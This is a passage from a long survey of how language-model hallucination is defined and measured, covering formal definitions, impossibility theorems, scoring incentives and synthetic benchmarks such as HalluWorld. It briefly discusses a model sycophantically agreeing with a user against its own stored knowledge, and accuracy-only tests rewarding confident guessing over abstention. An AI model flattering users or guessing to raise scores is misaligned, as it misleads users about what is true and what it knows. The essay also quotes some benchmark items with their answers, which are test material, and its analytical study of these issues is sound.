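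Under the definition, a correct answer reached by luck is also not a hallucination. Suppose a model has narrowed the Nobel Prize down to Fosse and Murakami and picks Fosse at random. Its output contains no false claim. Guessing like this will raise the error rate over many questions, but it can't be detected from this one output. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests built on the definition, is stricter. It counts any definite answer as a hallucination when the right response is "cannot determine". This fits the formula only if we take a definite answer to include the claim that the available evidence settles the question.

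### A definition of outputs or of beliefs?

Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that the user can observe. But their formula uses only claims and a reference, so the same claims and reference give the same result whatever happens inside the model.

The difference matters when a model asserts something that it internally represents as false. For example, a model might have the right laureate stored and normally name him, but have learned in training to agree with users. If a user insists that Murakami won and the model agrees, the answer is a hallucination under the formula. But Liu and colleagues also say that only errors that come from incorrect beliefs are hallucinations, and they classify cases where training or prompting makes a model sound surer than it is as "incentive or reward errors". By that standard, the model isn't hallucinating, so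 the commentary contradicts the formula.

They concede much of this, writing that a model with an excellent internal world model could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements when it has only partial information, and that a model with a poor one could avoid hallucinating by abstaining. So an inaccurate world model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hallucination. It is better to treat the formula as the definition, and "inaccurate world modelling" as a hypothesis about what causes many of the outputs that meet that definition.

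That hypothesis is difficult to test because, as Kim and colleagues say, nobody can verify from a model's outputs whether it possesses a piece of knowledge. As a substitute, they rephrase the same question without adding hints and check whether the model ever answers correctly. They tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and other factual questions. With ten rephrasings, the models answered correctly at least once on 62% of the questions they had first got wrong.

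This suggests that many false claims don't come from a missing fact. It is weaker evidence that the models knew the answers. On the median question of this kind, Gemma answered only 17% of the thirty rephrasings correctly and Llama 13%, and some of those answers may have been correct by chance.

Chess allows a more direct test, because researchers have trained simple programs to read the position of the pieces from the internal activity of a language model that plays chess. If the recovered position is correct but the model's statement about the board is wrong, the error comes from something other than its internal representation of the board. Liu and colleagues distinguish *HalluWorld* from this research because it only checks what a model states against the real position. They acknowledge that these stated beliefs may differ from what the model represents internally.

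### Three objections

Many researchers think that hallucination is mainly a problem of calibration, meaning the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On this view, models will always lack some facts, and they hallucinate because they answer anyway. Liu and colleagues cite a statistical account of this kind by Kalai and colleagues, who blame tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Liu and colleagues reply with another version of the missing-button example, in which the page does have a Submit button but the agent's internal picture of the page omits it. A well-calibrated agent will say that it is unsure how to proceed, which avoids a hallucination but leaves the user's payment incomplete.

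The reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. Someone who thinks hallucination is a matter of calibration can agree that an honest agent may be useless. By the formula, the agent has stopped hallucinating even though its world model is as bad as before, as the objector would predict.

Experiments also give the objection some support. Kim and colleagues repeated their test with an added instruction that invited the models to say "I don't know" but gave them no new facts. Among the questions the models had first got wrong, the share they answered wrongly and confidently every time fell from 36% to 4%, while the share on which they expressed uncertainty without ever being right rose from 2% to 32%. These figures exaggerate the effect on any single prompt, because one "I don't know" among all the variations was enough to move a question into the uncertain group. Even so, a hallucination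 rate based on false claims needs to be reported with the share of questions answered correctly.

A second group of researchers holds that models hallucinate because they lack access to information, and would stop if they could look things up. Liu and colleagues agree that retrieval helps a lot when $W$ consists of facts in documents, because it enlarges $V$. But a model can misread a document, or rely on its memory instead of the text. Retrieval also does little when the answer has to be inferred, as in their question about whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

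This reply is much better, and results from Kim and colleagues support it. They tested three methods that give a model outside knowledge. These methods corrected only about 20% of the errors they detected that had persisted through every rephrasing, while the other methods tested corrected close to none. Kim and colleagues suspect that correction depends on whether the added text contains the missing fact.

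Liu and colleagues argue that a common framework for defining hallucination lets researchers predict where a fix will work. For example, retrieval should help with factual questions but barely help a model predict what a program will do, because $W$ in that task is the state of the program. This is their reply to the last objection, that nobody needs a unified definition because engineers have made progress without one, by comparing summaries with their sources or checking whether an agent's actions are valid.

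Probably no one needed the framework to make that prediction. Its more modest use is in comparing results. If a model becomes more faithful in its summaries but less accurate about the world, two papers that each report one of these changes will seem to contradict each other until both state their $W$. Liu and colleagues also use the framework as a checklist for existing tests. FavaBench does fairly well because its logs record which documents were retrieved, whereas HaluEval leaves some cases ambiguous because neither the reference nor the model's view is clear.

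### Consistency in place of truth

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the definition leaves some choices open, including how to divide an output into claims. The conflict policy for sources that disagree may be subjective. No complete $W$ exists for open questions about the world, so a researcher has to substitute a bounded, dated reference, such as a Wikipedia snapshot or a set of clinical guidelines. Liu and colleagues accept that the aim then shifts from judging absolute truth to judging "referential consistency", or agreement with the named reference.

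In a chess game, a statement that agrees with the position and the rules is true, because they are all there is to know about the board. In natural text, the reference itself contains errors. If the answer key in the Wikipedia test from HalluLens is wrong nearly 3% of the time, as the sample suggests, a perfectly truthful model would appear to hallucinate on those questions, while a model that reproduced the key, including its mistakes, would get a perfect score. Differences of a point or two between good models could therefore reflect the key's errors as much as the models'.

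A named reference makes such problems easier to find. Anyone can look up the snapshot, correct it and score the answers again, which isn't possible when a paper reports only that a judge found 12% of claims to be false. But a shared definition doesn't make rates measured against different references comparable, and a developer who is free to choose the reference can choose one that makes its model look better.

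The definition is least helpful when official sources disagree, which is when people most want an authority to settle the question. For the question about moderate drinking, a researcher has to give priority to one of the two conflicting official reports or let the truth function return unknown. If it returns unknown, neither answer counts as a hallucination, as is also true under HalluLens.

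## Theorems that assume every answer is true or false

The truth function of Liu and colleagues can return "unknown". The three proofs that people most often cite to show that language models must hallucinate instead define every possible output as either right or wrong. The proofs are sound under those definitions, but they establish less than their titles suggest, and allowing questions with no settled answer weakens them to very different degrees.

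### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider statements whose truth nobody can work out from other text, such as that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. They call these statements factoids and assume that each document contains at most one. In their model, the training documents are independent draws from one fixed distribution of text. The facts are the factoids that this distribution can produce, and all other factoids are hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala also assume that hallucinations far outnumber facts, since there are many more lunches that Wilkins didn't eat than ones she did, and that all the factoids missing from the training text are equally likely to be true.

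Their result depends on how well the model is calibrated, in a slightly unusual sense. If a model generates each of a group of factoids with the same probability, those factoids should on average turn up in real text with that probability too. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, pushes models towards this. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the model's hallucination rate is at least

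$$m - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3r}{\eta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, $m$ is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by $n$, and $r$ is an upper limit on the ratio of facts to hallucinations. When $n$ is large and $r$ is tiny, the last two terms are close to zero, so a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate of at least about $m$.

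The proof relies on an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items that appear only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If half of the lunch posts in the training text report a lunch that no other post mentions, then about half of all future lunch posts will report lunches absent from that text. About half of a calibrated model's own lunch posts must also report such lunches. Nearly all of the unseen lunches it could report are false, and it can't distinguish them from the true ones.

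Kalai and Vempala deny that this makes hallucination inevitable. Post-training, which adjusts a pretrained model, can reduce hallucinations but make the model less well calibrated. They also see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in the training data or that follow from rules, such as 572 < 120523. Most published articles appear in many places, so the theorem doesn't explain the invented references that chatbots became notorious for.

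### A truth function built from the model's answers

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination without using probabilities. It assumes that every input $s$ has exactly one correct output, $f(s)$, and that some computer program can compute $f$. The language model is also a computable function, and it learns from a series of inputs paired with their correct outputs. The model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from $f(s)$ on at least one input.

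The proof adapts Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which he used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. In this invented example, the model's outputs are single digits, and each training example gives the model the correct answer to the next question.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| After one example | 5 | **2** | 9 |
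| After two examples | 5 | 3 | **3** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The correct answers come from adding one to each number in bold. The model learns every answer it sees, but it is always wrong about the next one, because whoever writes the answer key looks at the model's output first and picks a different answer. A slightly more elaborate version of this construction makes the model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

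An answer key written this way has nothing to do with arithmetic or Nobel laureates. For any one computable $f$, the program that computes $f$ gets every answer right. Xu and colleagues show that no single model can learn every computable $f$, and conclude that any model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate. The conclusion holds for some possible task, but it gives no reason to expect errors on the questions people actually ask.

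One of their more concrete tasks is to list every string of length $n$ made from two characters. For $n = 50$ the list has more than a quadrillion entries. A model whose running time grows only polynomially with $n$ will fail once $n$ is large enough, but most people would call this running out of time rather than hallucination.

Xu and colleagues also make two exceptions. A model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, but if it answers a question from outside its training data, the answer key can be written to make that answer wrong. The main theorem also doesn't apply to models that use databases or other external knowledge, because they learn about $f$ from sources other than examples.

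### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

The press has cited this work as proof that nobody can stop hallucinations. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that a model may fail on infinitely many questions and still have a tiny probability of error. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. If a model answers the first ten questions correctly and fails on all the rest, users will see an error less than 0.1% of the time.

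Suzuki and colleagues replace the single correct output with a set of acceptable outputs for each input. They prove that for some choice of these sets, every computable model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. But they also prove that for any choice, there is a training method that brings the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, given enough training examples with acceptable answers.

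Suzuki and colleagues' method is rote memorisation. Very long questions are rare, so the method ignores them and stores the answers to shorter ones. With enough data, it will have seen nearly every short question that anyone is likely to ask. The amount of data needed can be enormous, because there are more than $10^{28}$ strings of 20 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues accept this, and show that no method can do much better without stronger assumptions about language. They use the method to argue that when a real model hallucinates, the cause is its data or its algorithm rather than the diagonal argument, and they don't propose building such a model.

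I think this succeeds against the diagonal argument, but "not enough data" is a large exception. Suzuki and colleagues set aside Kalai and Vempala's theorem because they take it to be about training data that differs from the real world. That is a misreading, since both come from the same distribution in the theorem. The two results are compatible. If the distribution stays fixed and the training set keeps growing, the share of the data made up of facts seen once falls towards zero, and so does the lower bound on hallucination. No real training set is anywhere near that limit for facts such as what people ate for lunch.

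### Valid outputs and errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the statistical argument to errors of every kind. They divide the set of all plausible outputs into valid outputs, $V$, and errors, $E$. They assume that every plausible output belongs to exactly one of the two and that the training text contains only valid ones.

They then compare writing with marking. Imagine a test in which half of the items are drawn from the training text and the other half are random errors, and a classifier has to decide which items are valid. Any language model can serve as the classifier if it accepts the outputs to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on this "is it valid?" test, and $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error when it writes, then

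$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the outputs it accepts and the share of the training text that those outputs make up. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ should be small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could predict its training text better just by scaling the probabilities of those outputs up or down.

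The classifier can wrongly accept an error or wrongly reject a valid output. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates an accepted error with a probability above $1/|E|$, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. For wrongly rejected outputs, suppose they make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, 30% of what it generates will also be outputs that the classifier rejects. Very little of that 30% can be valid, because there are only $|V|$ valid outputs and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the rest must be errors.

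For example, suppose the training text has ten birthday records: three for Ana, two for Ben, two for Chloe, and one each for Dev, Ella and Finn. Three of the ten records are singletons, so by Turing's estimate about 30% of future records will be about new people. The model can memorise the birthdays of Dev, Ella and Finn, so its errors are about people it has never seen. For them, a classifier can do no better than a coin toss, so it is wrong on half of 30%, or 15%, of the test. Doubling this gives 30%. A model that picks dates at random for new people is wrong 364 times in 365, so its error rate is almost the same, at 29.9%.

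Ten records can only illustrate the idea. The full theorem, which also covers prompts and allows "I don't know" as a valid answer, holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For ten records the third term is about 15, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate. If 30% of the records are singletons and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% for a million records and 28% for a hundred million.

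Kalai and colleagues also reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answers only from a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and otherwise says "I don't know", never makes an error. It is also badly calibrated, because abstentions are far more common in its output than in its training text.

### Marks for guessing

Even if post-training can remove these errors, Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist because of the tests that developers try to do well on. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess can only help on such a test, so abstaining is never the best strategy, however unsure the model is.

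Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 25% chance of guessing correctly on each of the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 70 and makes 30 false statements on average.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects to score $p - (1-p)\lambda$ if it answers. This is above zero only if

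$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The examiner can make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold $t$ by setting the right-hand side equal to $t$, which gives $\lambda = t/(1-t)$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%. With a penalty of 3, the guessing model's score falls from 70 to −20, while the cautious model still scores 60.

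Negative marking is an old idea, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They want the instructions to state the threshold so that a model can adapt to it, and they want the field's main tests to adopt the penalty, not just specialised hallucination tests. They repeated the case against accuracy-based tests in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. The algebra shows what a test-taker who wants the highest score should do, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from accuracy-based tests. OpenAI accepts in *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary for general readers, that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

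### Outputs that are neither valid nor errors

As they stand, none of these proofs covers the question of whether moderate drinking is harmful. The diagonal argument is the easiest to repair, because "undetermined" can be the correct output. Suzuki and colleagues do something similar with the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. They accept an answer that says so. The diagonal argument still works with this change because it doesn't depend on truth, and it would work equally well with an answer key full of mistakes. But it fails if "I don't know" is acceptable for every question, because a model could then always give that answer and never be wrong.

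Kalai and Vempala leave out doubtful cases and assume an idealised world of clear-cut facts, because researchers don't agree on what counts as a hallucination. A researcher applying their theorem to citations, for example, can exclude those that differ from a real one only by a middle name. The theorem also gives a separate bound for each type of fact, so its result for birthdays still holds even though it doesn't cover disputed claims about alcohol.

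The 2025 theorem allows a third class of outputs, which Kalai and colleagues introduce for nonsense, but only if generating one counts as an error. If undetermined claims went into this class, every definite answer about a disputed topic would be an error. If they don't count as errors, the bound falls by their share of outputs. For example, if the theorem guarantees that at least 28% of outputs are false or undetermined, and 10% are undetermined, it guarantees only that at least 18% are false. Even this requires training text with no undetermined claims, and most writing about alcohol contains some.

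### Several acceptable answers

The theorem accounts for multiple valid answers by using the ratio of valid outputs to errors. Allowing ten ways to write each date barely changes this ratio, because each wrong date can also be written ten ways. Answers that differ in substance are a bigger problem. If a question has 50 acceptable answers and 100 plausible wrong ones, the theorem subtracts 50 percentage points from its guarantee. The ratio uses the largest number of valid answers and the smallest number of errors for any question in the set, so one open-ended question can eliminate the guarantee for thousands of birthday questions unless the researcher removes that question.

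Whether an answer is valid sometimes depends on something outside the text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They concede that their definition of an error can't cover this case, because it is based only on the prompt and the response.

Kalai and colleagues divide answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", but the third category can also overlap with the first. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reproduces test questions for which the correct answer in the key is "I have no comment" (to a question about whom Angelina Jolie is dating) or that the best medicine depends on the condition. Declining to answer the Jolie question earns full marks, whereas the argument about guessing relies on the assumption that declining always earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues themselves call their division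 a "false trichotomy", and defend it as better than one with no category for doubt.

### Training text that disagrees with itself

All three proofs assume clean training data. Kalai and colleagues expect real data, with its errors and half-truths, to produce even more errors, but they don't analyze this case formally. Their expectation is reasonable for plain falsehoods, since a model that matches its training text will reproduce them. It doesn't help when the text contains a dispute, because someone first has to decide which side is false.

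Under Kalai and Vempala's definition, as under HalluLens, neither answer about moderate drinking is a hallucination if the text contains both. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on their framework, points out that the framework has no notion of truth beyond the text itself. A model trained on a sample of Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, so Wikipedia's mistakes count as facts. Kalai and Vempala say they could specify the facts separately with some extra notation. The proof would still hold, but someone would have to list the facts.

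Xu and colleagues exclude disagreement, because two different answers to the same question can't both equal $f(s)$. Suzuki and colleagues allow training answers to differ as long as all of them are acceptable. They say their result essentially holds even with some bad answers, provided the most common answer to each question is acceptable. This condition fails for popular misconceptions, such as the belief that Edison invented the light bulb.

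One alternative is to classify outputs by whether they are supported instead of whether they are true. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines the failure as presenting something that comes only from the model's training as if a document, calculation or citation available to the model supported it. This definition also applies to disputed claims, but it brings back the problem of deciding what a document supports, which Maynez and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about.

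The penalty for wrong answers also makes errors in the answer key lower a truthful model's score more. If the key is wrong on three questions in a hundred, roughly the rate in the HalluLens sample, a truthful model scores 97 under ordinary marking but only 70 at a threshold of 90%, where it loses another 9 points for each error in the key. On a disputed question, whether the model should answer depends on how likely the examiner is to agree with it. A model that can predict which side the examiner took should answer confidently, even if the evidence is evenly balanced.

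## Exact-answer scoring in synthetic tasks

In synthetic tasks, researchers define the facts, so they know the correct answers. Some control a model's training data, so they also know which facts it has been trained on. Others question an already trained model about a small simulated world. In both cases, a program can score the answers without a judge or an annotator, but people still make many of the decisions that determine what the final percentage means.

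### Training on a known list of facts

When a chatbot gets someone's date of birth wrong, an outsider usually can't tell whether it never read the right date, read it but didn't learn it, or learned a wrong date from its training text. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these causes by training models from scratch only on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database about the real world.

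Each entry has a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Blue Harbour, release year, 1987" for an invented album. Hron and colleagues joined these into a string, with a marker before each part, and trained the models to predict the strings. To test a model, they gave it a subject and a predicate and had it complete the object. They counted the completion as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects that the training set lists for that subject and predicate. For example, an album has many tracks, so any track listed for it counted as correct.

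This is close to extrinsic hallucination as Bang and colleagues define it, except that here the researchers can search all of the training data. The facts come from the real world, but answers are scored against the list, including any mistakes in it.

Because the list is the reference, a model can't have learned a wrong answer from it, which rules out the third cause. To separate the other two, Hron and colleagues kept 19,311 entries out of training and compared the models' errors on seen and unseen facts. They split the entries by subject, so that everything about one album or person was either in training or kept out of it. Otherwise a model could work out a person's age from a date of birth it had seen, and the program would mark a correct deduction as a hallucination.

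### More facts, more hallucinations

The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even in 2024. For a list of a given length, larger models and models trained for longer hallucinated less. The models needed 20 or more passes through the list to get near their lowest hallucination rates, whereas developers at the time usually trained on ordinary text for one pass or a few. After its longest training on the shortest list (about 6.5 million entries), the largest model still gave wrong answers for about 5% of the facts it had seen. Every model got at least half of the unseen facts wrong, though nobody could have deduced many of these, such as the names of tracks. Very many passes eventually worsened performance on unseen facts.

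Lengthening the list tenfold raised the hallucination rate on seen facts. Each fact appeared only once per pass, so a longer list meant more to memorise. Ordinary text repeats popular facts in many wordings, and Hron and colleagues suspect this is why more text normally helps. Their result on list length is therefore a poor guide to how well a chatbot knows capital cities, though it may be a better guide to how well it knows obscure album tracks.

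The 5% figure also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses among likely continuations. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the hallucination rate to about 1.5%. But many questions had several right answers, such as the names of a paper's coauthors, and the model gave fewer of them over 16 attempts at low temperatures. The rate fell partly because the model repeated its safest answer.

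Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to find the remaining hallucinations. The strongest were copies of the tested model, retrained in full to judge its answers. They report that hallucinations from larger models were harder to detect, based on the area under the precision-recall curve. This score combines the share of a detector's flags that are right (precision) with the share of hallucinations it catches (recall), over every possible cut-off. The score depends on how common hallucinations are, although they state that it doesn't. A detector that flags answers at random scores about 0.5 if half of the answers are hallucinated, and about 0.05 if one in twenty is. The larger models hallucinated less, so their detectors would have scored lower even if they were equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Larger models' hallucinations may be harder to detect, but this score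 can't establish that.

### Stored facts that a question can't reach

Dividing facts into unseen and unlearned turned out to be too simple. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already trained models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. A program picked each person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work, and used templates to write them up in six sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies had also been in the training data.

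A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could predict the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer's name. When it had been trained on five shuffled versions, a classifier succeeded almost every time as soon as the person's name had appeared. The first model had apparently tied the employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the person, so it couldn't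 retrieve the employer from the name alone.

A wrong answer about a fact the model has seen may therefore mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact in a form it can't use to answer this question. Kim and colleagues' results with rephrased questions suggest the same for models that learned from ordinary text. Even when researchers fully control the training data, exact scoring measures whether a model can answer a particular question, not whether it has stored the fact.

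Allen-Zhu and Li gave no credit for synonyms or partial matches. In a second set of biographies, which another language model wrote in a freer style, the text might say "MIT" where the answer key has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The model learned which form to use from example questions about the other half of the people. Without those examples, the score would partly have measured whether the model could guess the answer key's style.

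### Hallucination as overconfidence

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies but measured hallucination without looking at answers at all. They recorded how much probability a model gave to the correct value of each fact, and converted it into a loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{correct value})$$

A model that has learned how common each university is, but nothing about individuals, has a predictable average loss, which Zucchet and colleagues call the no-knowledge baseline. For example, if 300 universities are equally common, such a model gives each a probability of 1/300, and its loss is ln 300, or about 5.7. If another model puts half of its probability on one university, picked without evidence, and splits the rest equally among the other 299, its average loss on people absent from its training data is about 6.4. Zucchet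 and colleagues count a loss above the baseline on such people as hallucination, because the model is more confident than its training data justifies.

By this measure, the model that gives every university a probability of 1/300 doesn't hallucinate. If it has to name one, it picks at random and is wrong 299 times in 300, so Hron and colleagues' program would mark nearly all of its answers as hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about this kind of calibrated model. Both scoring methods are exact and use a complete record of the facts, but they disagree on whether this model hallucinates.

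Zucchet and colleagues' models first learned how common each value was, then made no progress for a long time. When the models began to learn about individuals, they also became overconfident about 16,000 people who were not in the training text. They were still less confident about these people than about those in the text, so a detector could use the difference. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

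They also tried to teach a trained model about new people. Within a few hundred training steps, it had lost much of its information about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced this loss but didn't prevent it. Further training on people who had appeared only rarely in a model's training data caused no such loss, and raised its accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

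### Later biography experiments

Invented people have since become standard in this kind of research. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) uses them to study how learning new facts causes hallucinations, because most real facts may already have appeared in a model's earlier training. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) gives each of 400 invented people a salary specified to the dollar, since a model could guess a round number. It reports both exact and partial matches.

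*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) includes the case that Hron and colleagues excluded. Its training text contains 1,000 people whose biographies conflict, over either their university or their employer, and 1,000 whose biographies don't. The program has a complete record of both versions, but when two biographies name different universities for the same person, the record doesn't make either one true. The designer would have to add a rule for conflicts, such as treating the more frequent version as correct.

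*UT-ACA* (2026) has a separate "unknown" label for words that explicitly abstain. Its templates determine most labels automatically, but the researchers also checked the results by hand for mistakes and ambiguous cases.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes a language model trained entirely on synthetic text. Its makers tested it on 600 topics from outside the articles used as seeds for that text. The model abstained on 67% of these topics, compared with 20% of topics from the seed articles, while a comparison model abstained on only 7% of the outside topics. The difference could mean that the model recognises the limits of its knowledge, but when the makers searched all 77.9 million rows of the training text, only 302 of the 600 titles were absent. Even with the full training text, they could not be sure which topics it left out, because a search for exact titles can miss a topic that appears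 under another name. They also used a judge to decide which answers were abstentions, so only part of the measurement was exact.

### Questions about a simulated world

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model on invented people, but they can control the test. *HalluWorld*, which Liu and colleagues released in May 2026, applies their definition of hallucination to three domains, where a simulator, a chess engine or a computer's records supply the state of the world. It has 839 questions about gridworlds (simple games on a board of squares with keys, doors and hazards), 350 about chess, and 529 about records of an AI agent typing commands into a Linux terminal.

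The questions fall into five categories. Perception questions ask about what is in view, and memory questions ask about earlier events. Causal questions ask what an action did or would do. Uncertainty questions test whether a model recognises what the evidence does not determine, and compound questions combine several sources. Chess has no uncertainty questions because the board shows everything.

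In one gridworld level, the player faces rows of coloured balls and keys. The program stores the type, colour and position of every object and gives the model the scene as a table of two-letter codes, where "bB" is a blue ball and "rK" a red key. One question asks for the colour of the ball one column to the right and two rows ahead. The program looks up that ball's colour, stores it as the correct answer, and compares the model's answer with it.

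However, the answers in the example that Liu and colleagues print don't match its table. The answer given as correct is "red", but the table shows a blue ball at that position, and the only red one is elsewhere in the row. They mark two models wrong for answering "blue". They also give "14" as the correct number of blue balls, although the table contains 25. This level has a different layout for each random seed, so they most likely printed the table from one run beside the answers from another. That wouldn't affect the scores, but the same mismatch in the test itself would cause correct answers to be marked wrong, and readers couldn't detect it from the final percentage. Zucchet and colleagues' illustration has a smaller error of this kind, with a birth date of 16/05/2042 in the record and March 16 in the sentence meant to report it.

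Liu and colleagues take positions from real chess puzzles and add 14 random legal moves, so the resulting positions are unlikely to be in a model's training data. A chess engine then computes the answers. In one type of question, the model reads the moves of a long game and must give a legal next move. The engine lists every legal move (there are five in one example), and the program accepts any of them. People who write questions about the real world can rarely list every acceptable answer.

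The terminal questions are much closer to real work. In one record, an agent repeatedly edits source files while trying to get a program to compile. After each command, the test software logs the time the folder last changed, as a count of seconds, and a short code that changes whenever the folder's listing does.

| Command | What the agent did | Time (last three digits) | Listing code |
|---|---|---|---|
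| 0249 | Edited the timeline file | 356 | 661d |
| 0250 | Edited the header file | 356 | 48dd |
| 0251 | Deleted a line from another file | 356 | 48dd |
| 0252 | Tried to compile | 356 | 48dd |
| 0253 | Edited the header file | 371 | e0cf |
| 0254 | Edited the mesh file | 372 | e0cf |
| 0255 | Edited the timeline file | 372 | e0cf |
| 0256 | Edited the header file | 372 | 3dfc |

The question is which commands changed the listing code but not the time. The code changes at 0250, 0253 and 0256, but the time also changes at 0253, so the correct answer is 0250 and 0256. Anyone can check this from the table. The model has to find the same rows in a record that often runs to tens of thousands of characters.

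### The same model in three domains

Liu and colleagues tested about a dozen models, some with "thinking" on, meaning they write out intermediate reasoning before answering. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for two models with thinking on.

| Category | GPT-5.5, gridworld | GPT-5.5, chess | GPT-5.5, terminal | Claude Opus 4.6, gridworld | Claude Opus 4.6, chess | Claude Opus 4.6, terminal |
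|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 22.7 | 9.5 |
| Memory | 5.9 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 10.2 |
| Causal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 25.2 | 48.0 | 10.4 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1 | none asked | 23.1 | 3.4 | none asked | 39.4 |
| Compound | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| All questions | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 24.7 | 15.7 |

GPT-5.5 has nearly the same overall error rate in the gridworld and the terminal, but its errors fall in different categories. Causal questions are its worst category in the gridworld and among its best in the terminal. It makes almost no errors on uncertainty questions in the gridworld, but they account for most of its errors in the terminal. A developer who tested it only in gridworlds would conclude that it reliably abstains when it should. Much weaker models also do well on the gridworld's uncertainty questions. GPT-4o gets 0.5% of them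 wrong, compared with 47.1% of the uncertainty questions in the terminal.

Models with similar error rates on other tasks can differ widely on chess. Without thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 gets 5.9% of the gridworld questions and 33.3% of the chess questions wrong, while GPT-5.5 gets 4.8% and 48.3% wrong. All four error rates were computed from exact labels, but none is a good estimate of another.

The models' ranking can reverse on a single level. In one level, water advances by a row at each step, and the model has to predict which squares will still be passable. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on it, whereas OpenAI's o3 got 43.3% of the questions wrong.

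### Choices that remain when the truth is exact

The designer still chooses how to describe the world to the model, and that choice affects the error rate. GPT-4o-mini got 18.8% of the gridworld questions wrong when it received a list of objects, and 39.5% wrong when it received a drawn grid. These averages cover different mixes of levels, but Liu and colleagues also compared formats on the same levels, and on one of them, replacing the grid with a list lowered the error rate by 21.5 percentage points. Format may also explain some of the errors on causal questions, because all nine causal levels use a third format that combines the list with the grid and adds earlier observations.

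The timing of the questions affects the error rate even more. In another experiment, a separate model walked through 31 gridworld levels, and the tested models answered questions along the way. GPT-5.5 got 27.4% wrong when it followed the walk as a conversation and 40.7% wrong when it saw the same states without that history. Its error rate is about 5% on the main gridworld test, which has the same kinds of level and the same rules but asks questions at different points.

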